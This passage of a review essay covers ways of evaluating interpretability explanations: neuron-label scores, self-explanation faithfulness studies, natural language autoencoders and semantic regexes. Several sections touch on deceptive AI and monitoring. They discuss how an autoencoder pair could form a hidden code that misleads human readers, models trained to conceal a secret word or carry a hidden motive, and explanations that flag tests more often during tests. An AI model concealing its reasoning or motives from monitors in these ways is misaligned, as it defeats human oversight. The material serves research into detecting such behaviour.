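In the bottom row, simulation and detection scores are stable when a label is reworded without changing its meaning, as they should be. The row for random draws is worrying because, with new examples from the same collection, a feature's old simulation score did not predict its new one, and the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and EleutherAI had already noticed that its evaluator failed completely to recognise wrongly marked texts.

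This instability was not visible in the averages. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Comparing methods by their averages still requires care, because the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of sparse autoencoder did, on every score and in both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

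Some of the variation between collections may be legitimate, since a feature for program code will score differently on Wikipedia. That cannot explain the variation between draws, or between two collections of general web text. The study used a single evaluator model and one layer per network, so it probably misses other sources of variation. Its results mean that comparisons of formats, such as the one that found semantic regexes score about as well as prose, need to test both formats on the same texts, and that several draws are better than one.

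### Is the prose at fault, or the neuron?

A label may score badly because the explainer described the neuron badly, or because no short description fits the neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that many neurons have several roles and write a separate label for each role. A language model drafts a broad description from the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and a second model splits the draft into single conditions. An algorithm then groups the conditions by meaning. A third model revises each group's label about five times, each time using feedback on how well the earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

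The method found 2.2 to 2.5 roles per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Revising the labels raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.489 to 0.589 in an early layer of Qwen3-4B. The units being described, the format and the number of roles all stayed the same, so this gain came entirely from better wording.

These counts seem to conflict with two findings from autumn 2026. Cammarata found that most neurons have one main job, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting roles. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel has two roles if we group the texts that activate it, but only one if we look at its effect. Cammarata also counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron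 with one job for each sign counts as clean, even though a single label for both would have to describe an odd mixture.

If the autumn findings hold more widely, neurons account for fewer bad labels than the theory of superposition suggested. They still account for some, at least in older models. OpenAI found that labels scored better when it trained networks with a different activation function, the simple function that a neuron applies to its total. This change affects the neurons but not the language of the labels. Labels written in prose can be vague, but they don't have to be. Revision, better examples and stronger explainers all improved labels that were still written in prose, which suggests that much of the failure in 2023 was due to the way GPT-4 wrote and checked its labels. Even with better writing, a reader must still decide where a category such as "times of day" ends.

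### Models' accounts of their own decisions

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Its explanation can be fluent and plausible without being faithful, so researchers increasingly test whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's output (simulatability). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and the explanation and predicts the output. This test is easy to pass because the explanation often reveals the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets the input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

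Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the counterfactual version to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven well-known data sets. A model might read a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and so on, judge whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. The changed input was another case from the same data set that differed in at most two entries. Five smaller models predicted the answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

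NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the NSG is 0.10/0.30 ≈ 33%.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain was largest on diabetes diagnoses, at 43% on average, and smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

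*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison that used human judges as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reported a less encouraging result. The study looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to mostly real user prompts and used an investigator model to find the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`, claiming that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9 when the code returns values from 2 to 11. The error occurred in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, so the misleading names were largely responsible.

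The researchers used such experiments to build a test in which a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour substantially. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.812 when it could also look up the active sparse autoencoder features and their prose labels. Text from natural language autoencoders did not help either. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned a causal link between them.

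Without special training, the models were also bad at predicting their own behaviour. When asked whether removing a hint from the prompt would change its answer, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes, whether or not that was true, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. After training on the investigator's explanations, the models gave accounts that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the accounts contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

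The two studies differ in ways that may explain why only one of them found a clear benefit from self-explanations. A patient record has about ten entries, so an explanation that names the important ones gives the reader most of the relevant information. The cause of an odd reply could be anything in a long prompt, and the model has no list to choose from. The readers also differed, and the usefulness of a self-explanation, like its compactness, depends on what the reader already knows. Mayne and colleagues note that their predictors were not the strongest available, and a strong reader can infer more from the conversation itself, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

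The studies also disagree on whether models can explain or predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that a model's own explanations have a real but small advantage, and that most of the gain could have come from another model's explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

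### Testing an explanation claim by claim

One can check an explanation's claims before anyone relies on them, instead of scoring the finished explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation of another network's decision and splits it into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three experiments whose outcome the claim predicts, and runs them on the network. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges those it could not settle.

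One test of FAX used networks trained to play Crafter, a survival game. A draft explanation might include the claim that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the network again. If the network still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

To score the final text, an evaluator model derived five predictions from it about what the network would do in altered game states, and the researchers ran the network to see how many came true. Across 41 scenarios, FAX explanations scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best competing method. Without the experiments, the same system scored 0.17, or 0.18 when the model reflected on its draft and rewrote it. Explanations from all three versions were about equally fluent, so a reader could not have identified the better ones by style. The experiments also increased the text that the language model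 processed per question from 14,900 tokens to 38,700.

The results were less clear on three standard data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model that never examined the network scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70. Apparently, general knowledge about the subject is enough to guess what such a network does. When Kim and colleagues retrained each network without its most important input, the language model's score fell, while FAX scored 0.71. A good simulation score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful when general knowledge already predicts the network's behavior.

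Kim and colleagues also warn that the predictions used to test an explanation depend on what it covers. An explanation that states only that the player sleeps when its energy is low leads to a few easy predictions, whereas a full account of when the player mines, fights and explores leads to harder ones. An explanation can therefore get a higher score by covering less. For this reason, they also report how informative each explanation is, which an evaluator model rated at 0.90 both with and without the experiments. They suggest adding a fixed set of game states that does not depend on the explanation. Mayne and colleagues already choose their changed inputs independently of the explanation. Leaving cases out then doesn't raise the score, because the explanation gives the reader no help in predicting them.

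## Natural language autoencoders and the test of reconstruction

Researchers can test a neuron's label on many inputs, but an explanation of a single activation applies to only one token of one text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a check for such explanations, in which a second model has to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, also uses the result to train the model that writes the explanations.

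### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the network under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and include a special token in the prompt. They replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

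Let h be the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstructor's guess. Training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always guessing the average activation, h̄, gives 0. The NLAs that Anthropic released scale both h and R(z) to length 1, so the text does not have to convey the activation's length. The squared distance between the two scaled vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. If the activations' average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from the guesses, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 and the average cosine is 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925.

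Plain copies of the network can't do this. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one by listing what a language model would use to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activation might contain. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

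The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that receive a higher reward. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error receive a higher reward. The reconstructor trains on the same texts at the same time. Since the reward depends only on the error, gibberish would receive the same reward as readable text if the reconstructor could decode it equally well. To keep the text readable, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

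For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. Training and using the autoencoders both take a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains.

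### What better reconstruction does to the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the explanations became more informative, using five settings in which they knew something that the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on text classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well in all five settings, so these scores are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that NLAs reveal anything that isn't in the text.

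A rising FVE could also mean that the two models are developing a hidden code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To check the readable explanations for a code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they removed contradictions or compressed the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove information.

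Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score alone could never rule out a hidden code. Let V be the verbaliser, and let σ be a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "rewarded" and "punished" wherever they occur. Suppose V applies this rule to everything it writes, and R undoes it before reading:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

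In this notation, the step on the right comes first. The two swaps cancel, so the reconstructed activations and the FVE stay the same, but a human reader would wrongly conclude that the network expects a punishment when it expects a reward. Paraphrasing would expose a code that relied on exact wording, but could miss a swap that extended to synonyms. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, because both models begin with the ordinary meanings of the words.

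False claims are a more serious problem in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations contained a substantial rate of false claims about the input text, which researchers call confabulations. This rate stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

The trend was worse in open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and had a judge model compare each claim with the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose with the FVE. This share was between 76% and 93% in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. It includes unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate of false claims for the Claude models.

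From these explanations alone, a judge could still pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Lek and colleagues also show that some true and informative statements receive no reward. If μ(z) is the average of the activations that a text z could describe, the best guess has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2, the same as without any text. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor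 a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the text to remove the noise, which makes this information useful. In their experiments, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

Another option is to reward true claims directly, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried on the open model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The claims became considerably more accurate when this was done during a short final phase of training. Doing it throughout training also reduced false claims, but made the text vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the judge throughout described the text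 as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, objected to this standard. Their argument runs as follows:

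1. The reconstruction test scores a text only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is, but not what that activation does in the network.
3. A text explains an activation faithfully only if the role it describes is the role that the activation really plays.
4. A text can therefore pass the reconstruction test while saying nothing, or something false, about what the activation does.

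They give the example of a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not affect the score, although that part contains the explanation. Replacing it with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

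In practice, those words probably would move the reconstruction towards activations for texts about social class, and the false statement would lose some of the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that this can happen, but reply that the statement then loses reward because it moves the reconstruction away from the original, not because it is false. They are right, and this is enough to show that a high FVE does not guarantee a faithful explanation. But experiments are needed to find out how often the two go together in trained NLAs.

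Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. So the training rewards truth to some extent, though the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score based only on how close a claim is to the text would produce the same order, because true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't test claims about what an activation does.

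### An NLA that started on false statements

An experiment from summer 2026 tested how much reconstruction depends on the explanations being true. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. Claude wrote the usual summaries for the control. For the other, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false. When the text described a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

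As Denamganaï notes, the NLA that started on false statements reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the control. A judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, up from 0.08% before reinforcement learning. In the control, reinforcement learning lowered this share from 21% to 7.6%, so most of the control's claims were also implausible.

Such texts can still identify activations for two likely reasons. First, they contain a few true details that matter a lot. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final passage of each summary, which deals with that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary systematically with the text. If Portuguese fishing villages tend to come up when the text is about textile crafts, a reconstructor can learn the connection even if the statement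 is false.

The experiment is strong evidence that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. It goes further than the example about bad news, in which the identifying words were true. But the judge compared the claims with the input text, not with the network's computation, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the kind of claims that most concern Šekrst and Geld. The model was also small and already dated, and the researchers trained on only 20,000 documents.

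A larger NLA, for Claude Opus 4.6, made more accurate claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. It was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those that named an entity and 24% of those about specific details. The models and judges differ too much for a precise comparison, but a higher FVE clearly did not go with more truthful text here.

### Which parts of the text to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read the explanations for their themes and not to rely on single details. For example, one explanation for a text on Korean historical records got the subject right but mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the text. They also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared in several explanations were more likely to be true. Repetition is weaker evidence here than it would be from independent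 sources, because the same verbaliser writes every explanation and may repeat a mistake.

They tested some explanations causally by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the real activation with a chosen strength α:

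h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the original activation with the edited reconstruction. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

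In a second experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and the resulting change to the activation made odd answers much more common. The edit did more than promote a word it contained, because it did not mention odd numbers as the new answer.

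Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link between the activations and the answers. They add that the evidence for this link comes from the intervention, since the reconstruction score would have been the same without it. They note that the second experiment doesn't establish whether the activation holds a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

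There is also good evidence that the verbaliser uses the activation rather than making up a likely text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in the well-known example "king − man + woman", which should give something close to "queen". At the position of the word itself, between 80% and 87% of the explanations of such combinations named the expected word, depending on the model, and the explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted one. No input text had produced the combined activation, so the verbaliser could not have been summarising one. In another test, they subtracted a model's activations from those of versions that had each been trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these versions, explanations of the difference revealed the word.

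Other methods have confirmed several findings first made with an NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in its original language. In another case, the model ignored the result of a rigged calculator and reported its own answer. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and this was supported by an attribution graph, which traces the influence of one feature on another.

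Anthropic also reports a test with a known answer. An automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

This support is weakest for the claims that matter most. The explanations describe a situation as a test more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if an activation responded to artificial-sounding prompts, even if the network did not represent the situation as a test. Researchers also have no known answer against which to check claims about hidden motives in an ordinary model.

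### How much a reader can learn

Denamganaï measured what readers could learn from Anthropic's NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and changed one or two claims in each to produce false versions. A judge model read the NLA's explanation and picked the account that fitted it best. Its score is the average share of false versions that it ranked below the true one. Some false versions look suspicious whatever the explanation, so the baseline is the judge's score with an explanation from a different conversation. The gain is the share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score that the correct explanation closes, as in the simulatability tests of Mayne and colleagues.

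For Qwen, the score was 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, a gain of 0.052/0.437 ≈ 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained nearly 100%. It was much easier to tell which conversation an explanation belonged to. When the false accounts came from other conversations, most of the automatic readers gained between 58% and 74% for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld predicted this difference between identifying and describing, although the accounts again concerned the text and not the computation.

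A further test did concern the computation. Denamganaï had the models answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to determine whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could partly predict this from the activation. On one of the two sets of questions, given one case where the hint caused the answer and one where it did not, the classifier ranked the first higher 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. The test covered only the activation just before the answer, so explanations at other tokens might have mentioned it.

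The evaluation results that Bazzani and Mossing published in November 2026 are more mixed. In one evaluation, Qwen3-8B had to predict the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it predicted more accurately from NLA explanations than from the original text, so the explanations made available some information that the model could not otherwise report.

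Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. All their evaluations improved over the first 100 training steps, but this one then levelled off. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about the hint's effect. Denamganaï's classifier results make that less likely, at least for the two models in that study. Reconstruction continued to improve, but scores later declined on two other tasks: naming a method the model might have used to solve a maths problem, and identifying the period of a book.

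One of Bazzani and Mossing's variants shows how an NLA could reconstruct well without explaining much. Its verbaliser received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and had to convey the last activation. On average, its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the variant reached about 0.8. Copying could therefore account for much of the variant's score. They saw no clear harm in their other evaluations, where the variant did about as well as the ordinary NLA or better, except on one task early in training.

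An activation oracle is a language model that answers researchers' questions about an activation. It learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know, with no reconstruction test. Researchers can ask directly about what interests them, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles confidently invented answers. In Denamganaï's test with altered accounts, the judge's gain was 19% when an oracle's answers replaced the explanations of Gemma's NLA. However, the oracle had received only one general request and was reading a layer it had not been trained on.

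Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs present their explanations in two fields. One would contain what identifies the activation, and the other would contain claims about what the activation does, each treated as a hypothesis until it passed an intervention. Researchers could check a claim by editing it and running both versions through the reconstructor, as in the "mouse" experiment. If the reconstruction stays the same, the FVE doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and see whether the network behaves as the claim predicts.

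## Semantic regexes and other restricted description languages

Free text can describe anything, but two writers will describe the same neuron in different words. A restricted description language has a few building blocks and fixed rules for combining them. This could make descriptions shorter, easier to compare and harder to misread, but it may not be able to describe some neurons and features.

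### Formulas built from labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas. They studied a network that recognises scenes in photographs, using images whose pixels were labelled with concepts such as "water", "sink" or "pink". They counted a neuron as firing on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest, and searched for a formula combining concepts that covered the same pixels. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the neuron and the formula cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

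For one neuron, "water" had an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. For another, the best single concept was "bullring", at 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that listed various courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17. The average over the layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and allowing more than ten added little. Some rise was inevitable, because allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score. Even with up to ten concepts, the formulas usually fitted badly, since an IoU of 0.099 means that only about a tenth of the pixels covered by either the neuron or the formula are covered by both.

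The fixed vocabulary also made some formulas hard to read. One neuron seems to detect vertical rails, but the images had no label for those, so it got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The phrase "vertical rails" would have been shorter and clearer.

Trying every formula would have taken about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best formulas at each length and extended only those. Such a search can miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron fires on patches 1, 2 and 3 of an image with six patches. Concept A covers patches 1, 2, 5 and 6, B covers 1, 2 and 4, and C covers 1, 3, 5 and 6. A search that keeps only one formula at each length starts with B (IoU 2/4) and extends it to "B AND A" (2/3), which adding C does not improve. But "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers patches 1 to 4, for an IoU of 3/4. The search never tries this formula because it discarded C at the start.

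La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, designed an algorithm that finds the best formula in about the same time as the older kind of search. When concepts could overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best. Nobody can give such a guarantee for prose labels, because it requires a language in which a program can score every possible description.

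### The semantic regex language

Semantic regexes, the patterns that Boggust and colleagues proposed for language models, take their name from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for strings. To design the language, the researchers looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that displays features with their strongest examples. They added elements until they could describe every feature they had examined. A pattern has three kinds of basic element:

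- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches words related in meaning, such as "red" and "blue".

Elements written side by side must appear one directly after the other in the text, and an upright bar between two elements means "or". For example, `[:field animal:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field animal:]` matches both "cats and dogs" and "horse or mule". A question mark makes an element optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context restricts a pattern to a topic, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

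Suppose a feature fires on the lengths of time in "sentenced to 30 years in prison", "ten months in prison" and "1 month behind bars". The explainer can build a pattern as follows:

1. The three phrases have no string in common that would identify them, so a symbol won't do.
2. The pattern `[:lexeme year:]|[:lexeme month:]` finds all three, but it would miss "90 days".
3. The pattern `[:field duration:]` includes days, but it also matches "spent four years living in California", which Boggust and colleagues give as a near miss.
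4. All the examples are about prison sentences, so the explainer adds that as the context and gets `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`.

These steps follow the explainer's instructions, which also include writing a short prose explanation before the pattern. Boggust and colleagues found that this explanation helped the model keep to the syntax.

The words inside a field or context are ordinary English, so a reader must still judge whether "life" counts as a duration, or whether a text about bail counts as being about prison sentences. The researchers' prompts include `[:field Capitalized Word:]`, which describes spelling rather than meaning. A field can therefore contain nearly any prose description. The notation removes ambiguity mainly from the symbols and the order of the parts.

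### Scores against two kinds of prose

Boggust and colleagues compared the patterns with labels from two prose methods. One asks the explainer to complete a sentence and produces short labels, and the other asks for a description of what the examples have in common and produces longer ones. They tested 100 features per layer from one set of sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 and two sets for Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator. Generation, detection, fuzzing and steering scores work much as they do for prose labels. For the other two scores, the evaluator rates how well texts fit the description. Responsiveness measures how well these ratings put the texts in order of activation, and purity how well they separate texts on which the feature fires from the rest. The averages for GPT-2 were:

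| | Generation | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Longer prose | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Short prose | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns are as accurate as prose, which is broadly right but somewhat generous. The longer prose had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons (six scores on each of three sets of features). The researchers also tested whether the patterns were at most 5% worse than the longer prose, and could show this in five comparisons: generation on all three sets, detection on GPT-2 and responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. The gap was widest on purity, at 0.12 to 0.19. The patterns did clearly better than short prose on generation but worse on purity.

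On the generation score for GPT-2, the two prose methods differ by 0.25, while the patterns and the longer prose differ by only 0.02. How a label is written therefore affects this score far more than whether it is prose.

Besides format, the methods also differed in how many examples the explainer saw and which tokens those examples highlighted. For patterns, the examples highlighted every token above 30% of the feature's maximum activation, but for longer prose the threshold was 60%. The fuzzing test used the same two thresholds, so it marked different tokens for the two formats. The data are not enough to determine which format these differences favoured.

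The patterns might also have scored lower because the evaluator knew the notation only from a brief description and a few examples, and Boggust and colleagues saw models misinterpret elements of it. They repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features with the stronger GPT-4o in both roles, and report that the relative results hardly changed. That is true of the comparison with longer prose, where the purity gap went from 0.13 to 0.12, but short prose improved much more than the patterns did. With GPT-4o-mini, short prose scored slightly below the patterns on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness. With GPT-4o, it was level or slightly ahead on the first two and clearly ahead on responsiveness, at 0.90 against 0.84. GPT-4o is now long out of date, so newer models may give different results.

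### Length and consistency

The patterns had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for longer prose and 55 for short prose. One prose label used 17 words to describe a feature that fires on "54", adding that the number often stands for a year or a time in connection with events, while the pattern for the same feature was `[:symbol 54:]`.

Much of this difference comes from wordy labels, and prose doesn't have to be wordy. The phrase "clock times followed by p.m." has 28 characters, one fewer than the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Short prose came within 14 characters of the patterns just because its prompt asked for the end of a sentence. A reader of patterns also has to learn the notation first, though only once for thousands of descriptions. The explainer's fixed instructions and examples took 993 tokens for patterns and 483 for longer prose.

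The patterns have a clearer advantage in consistency. Boggust and colleagues took five GPT-2 features per layer and had the explainer describe each feature five times, using a different random sample of its examples each time. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for patterns, 12.2% for short prose and 0.0% for longer prose. Consistent descriptions make redundant features easier to find. For example, two Gemma features fire on the word "Advertisement". Their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both got the pattern `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

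Counting identical strings is a harsh test for prose, because two labels with the same meaning count as different if a single word differs. Vagueness also raises the score, and a language with only one possible description would be perfectly consistent. The patterns' accuracy scores were too high for vagueness alone to explain their consistency. They still differed two thirds of the time, because the language allows several patterns for the same feature. For example, the explainer sometimes wrote `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes `[:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:]`, because the rules don't specify whether capital letters matter.

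Researchers can also count the elements in a pattern. Across 1,000 features per layer, patterns for later layers had more elements and used more fields, which suggests that later features are more complex and abstract. The count also depends on the explainer model, which may list the examples one by one if it fails to find their common theme.

### What readers understood

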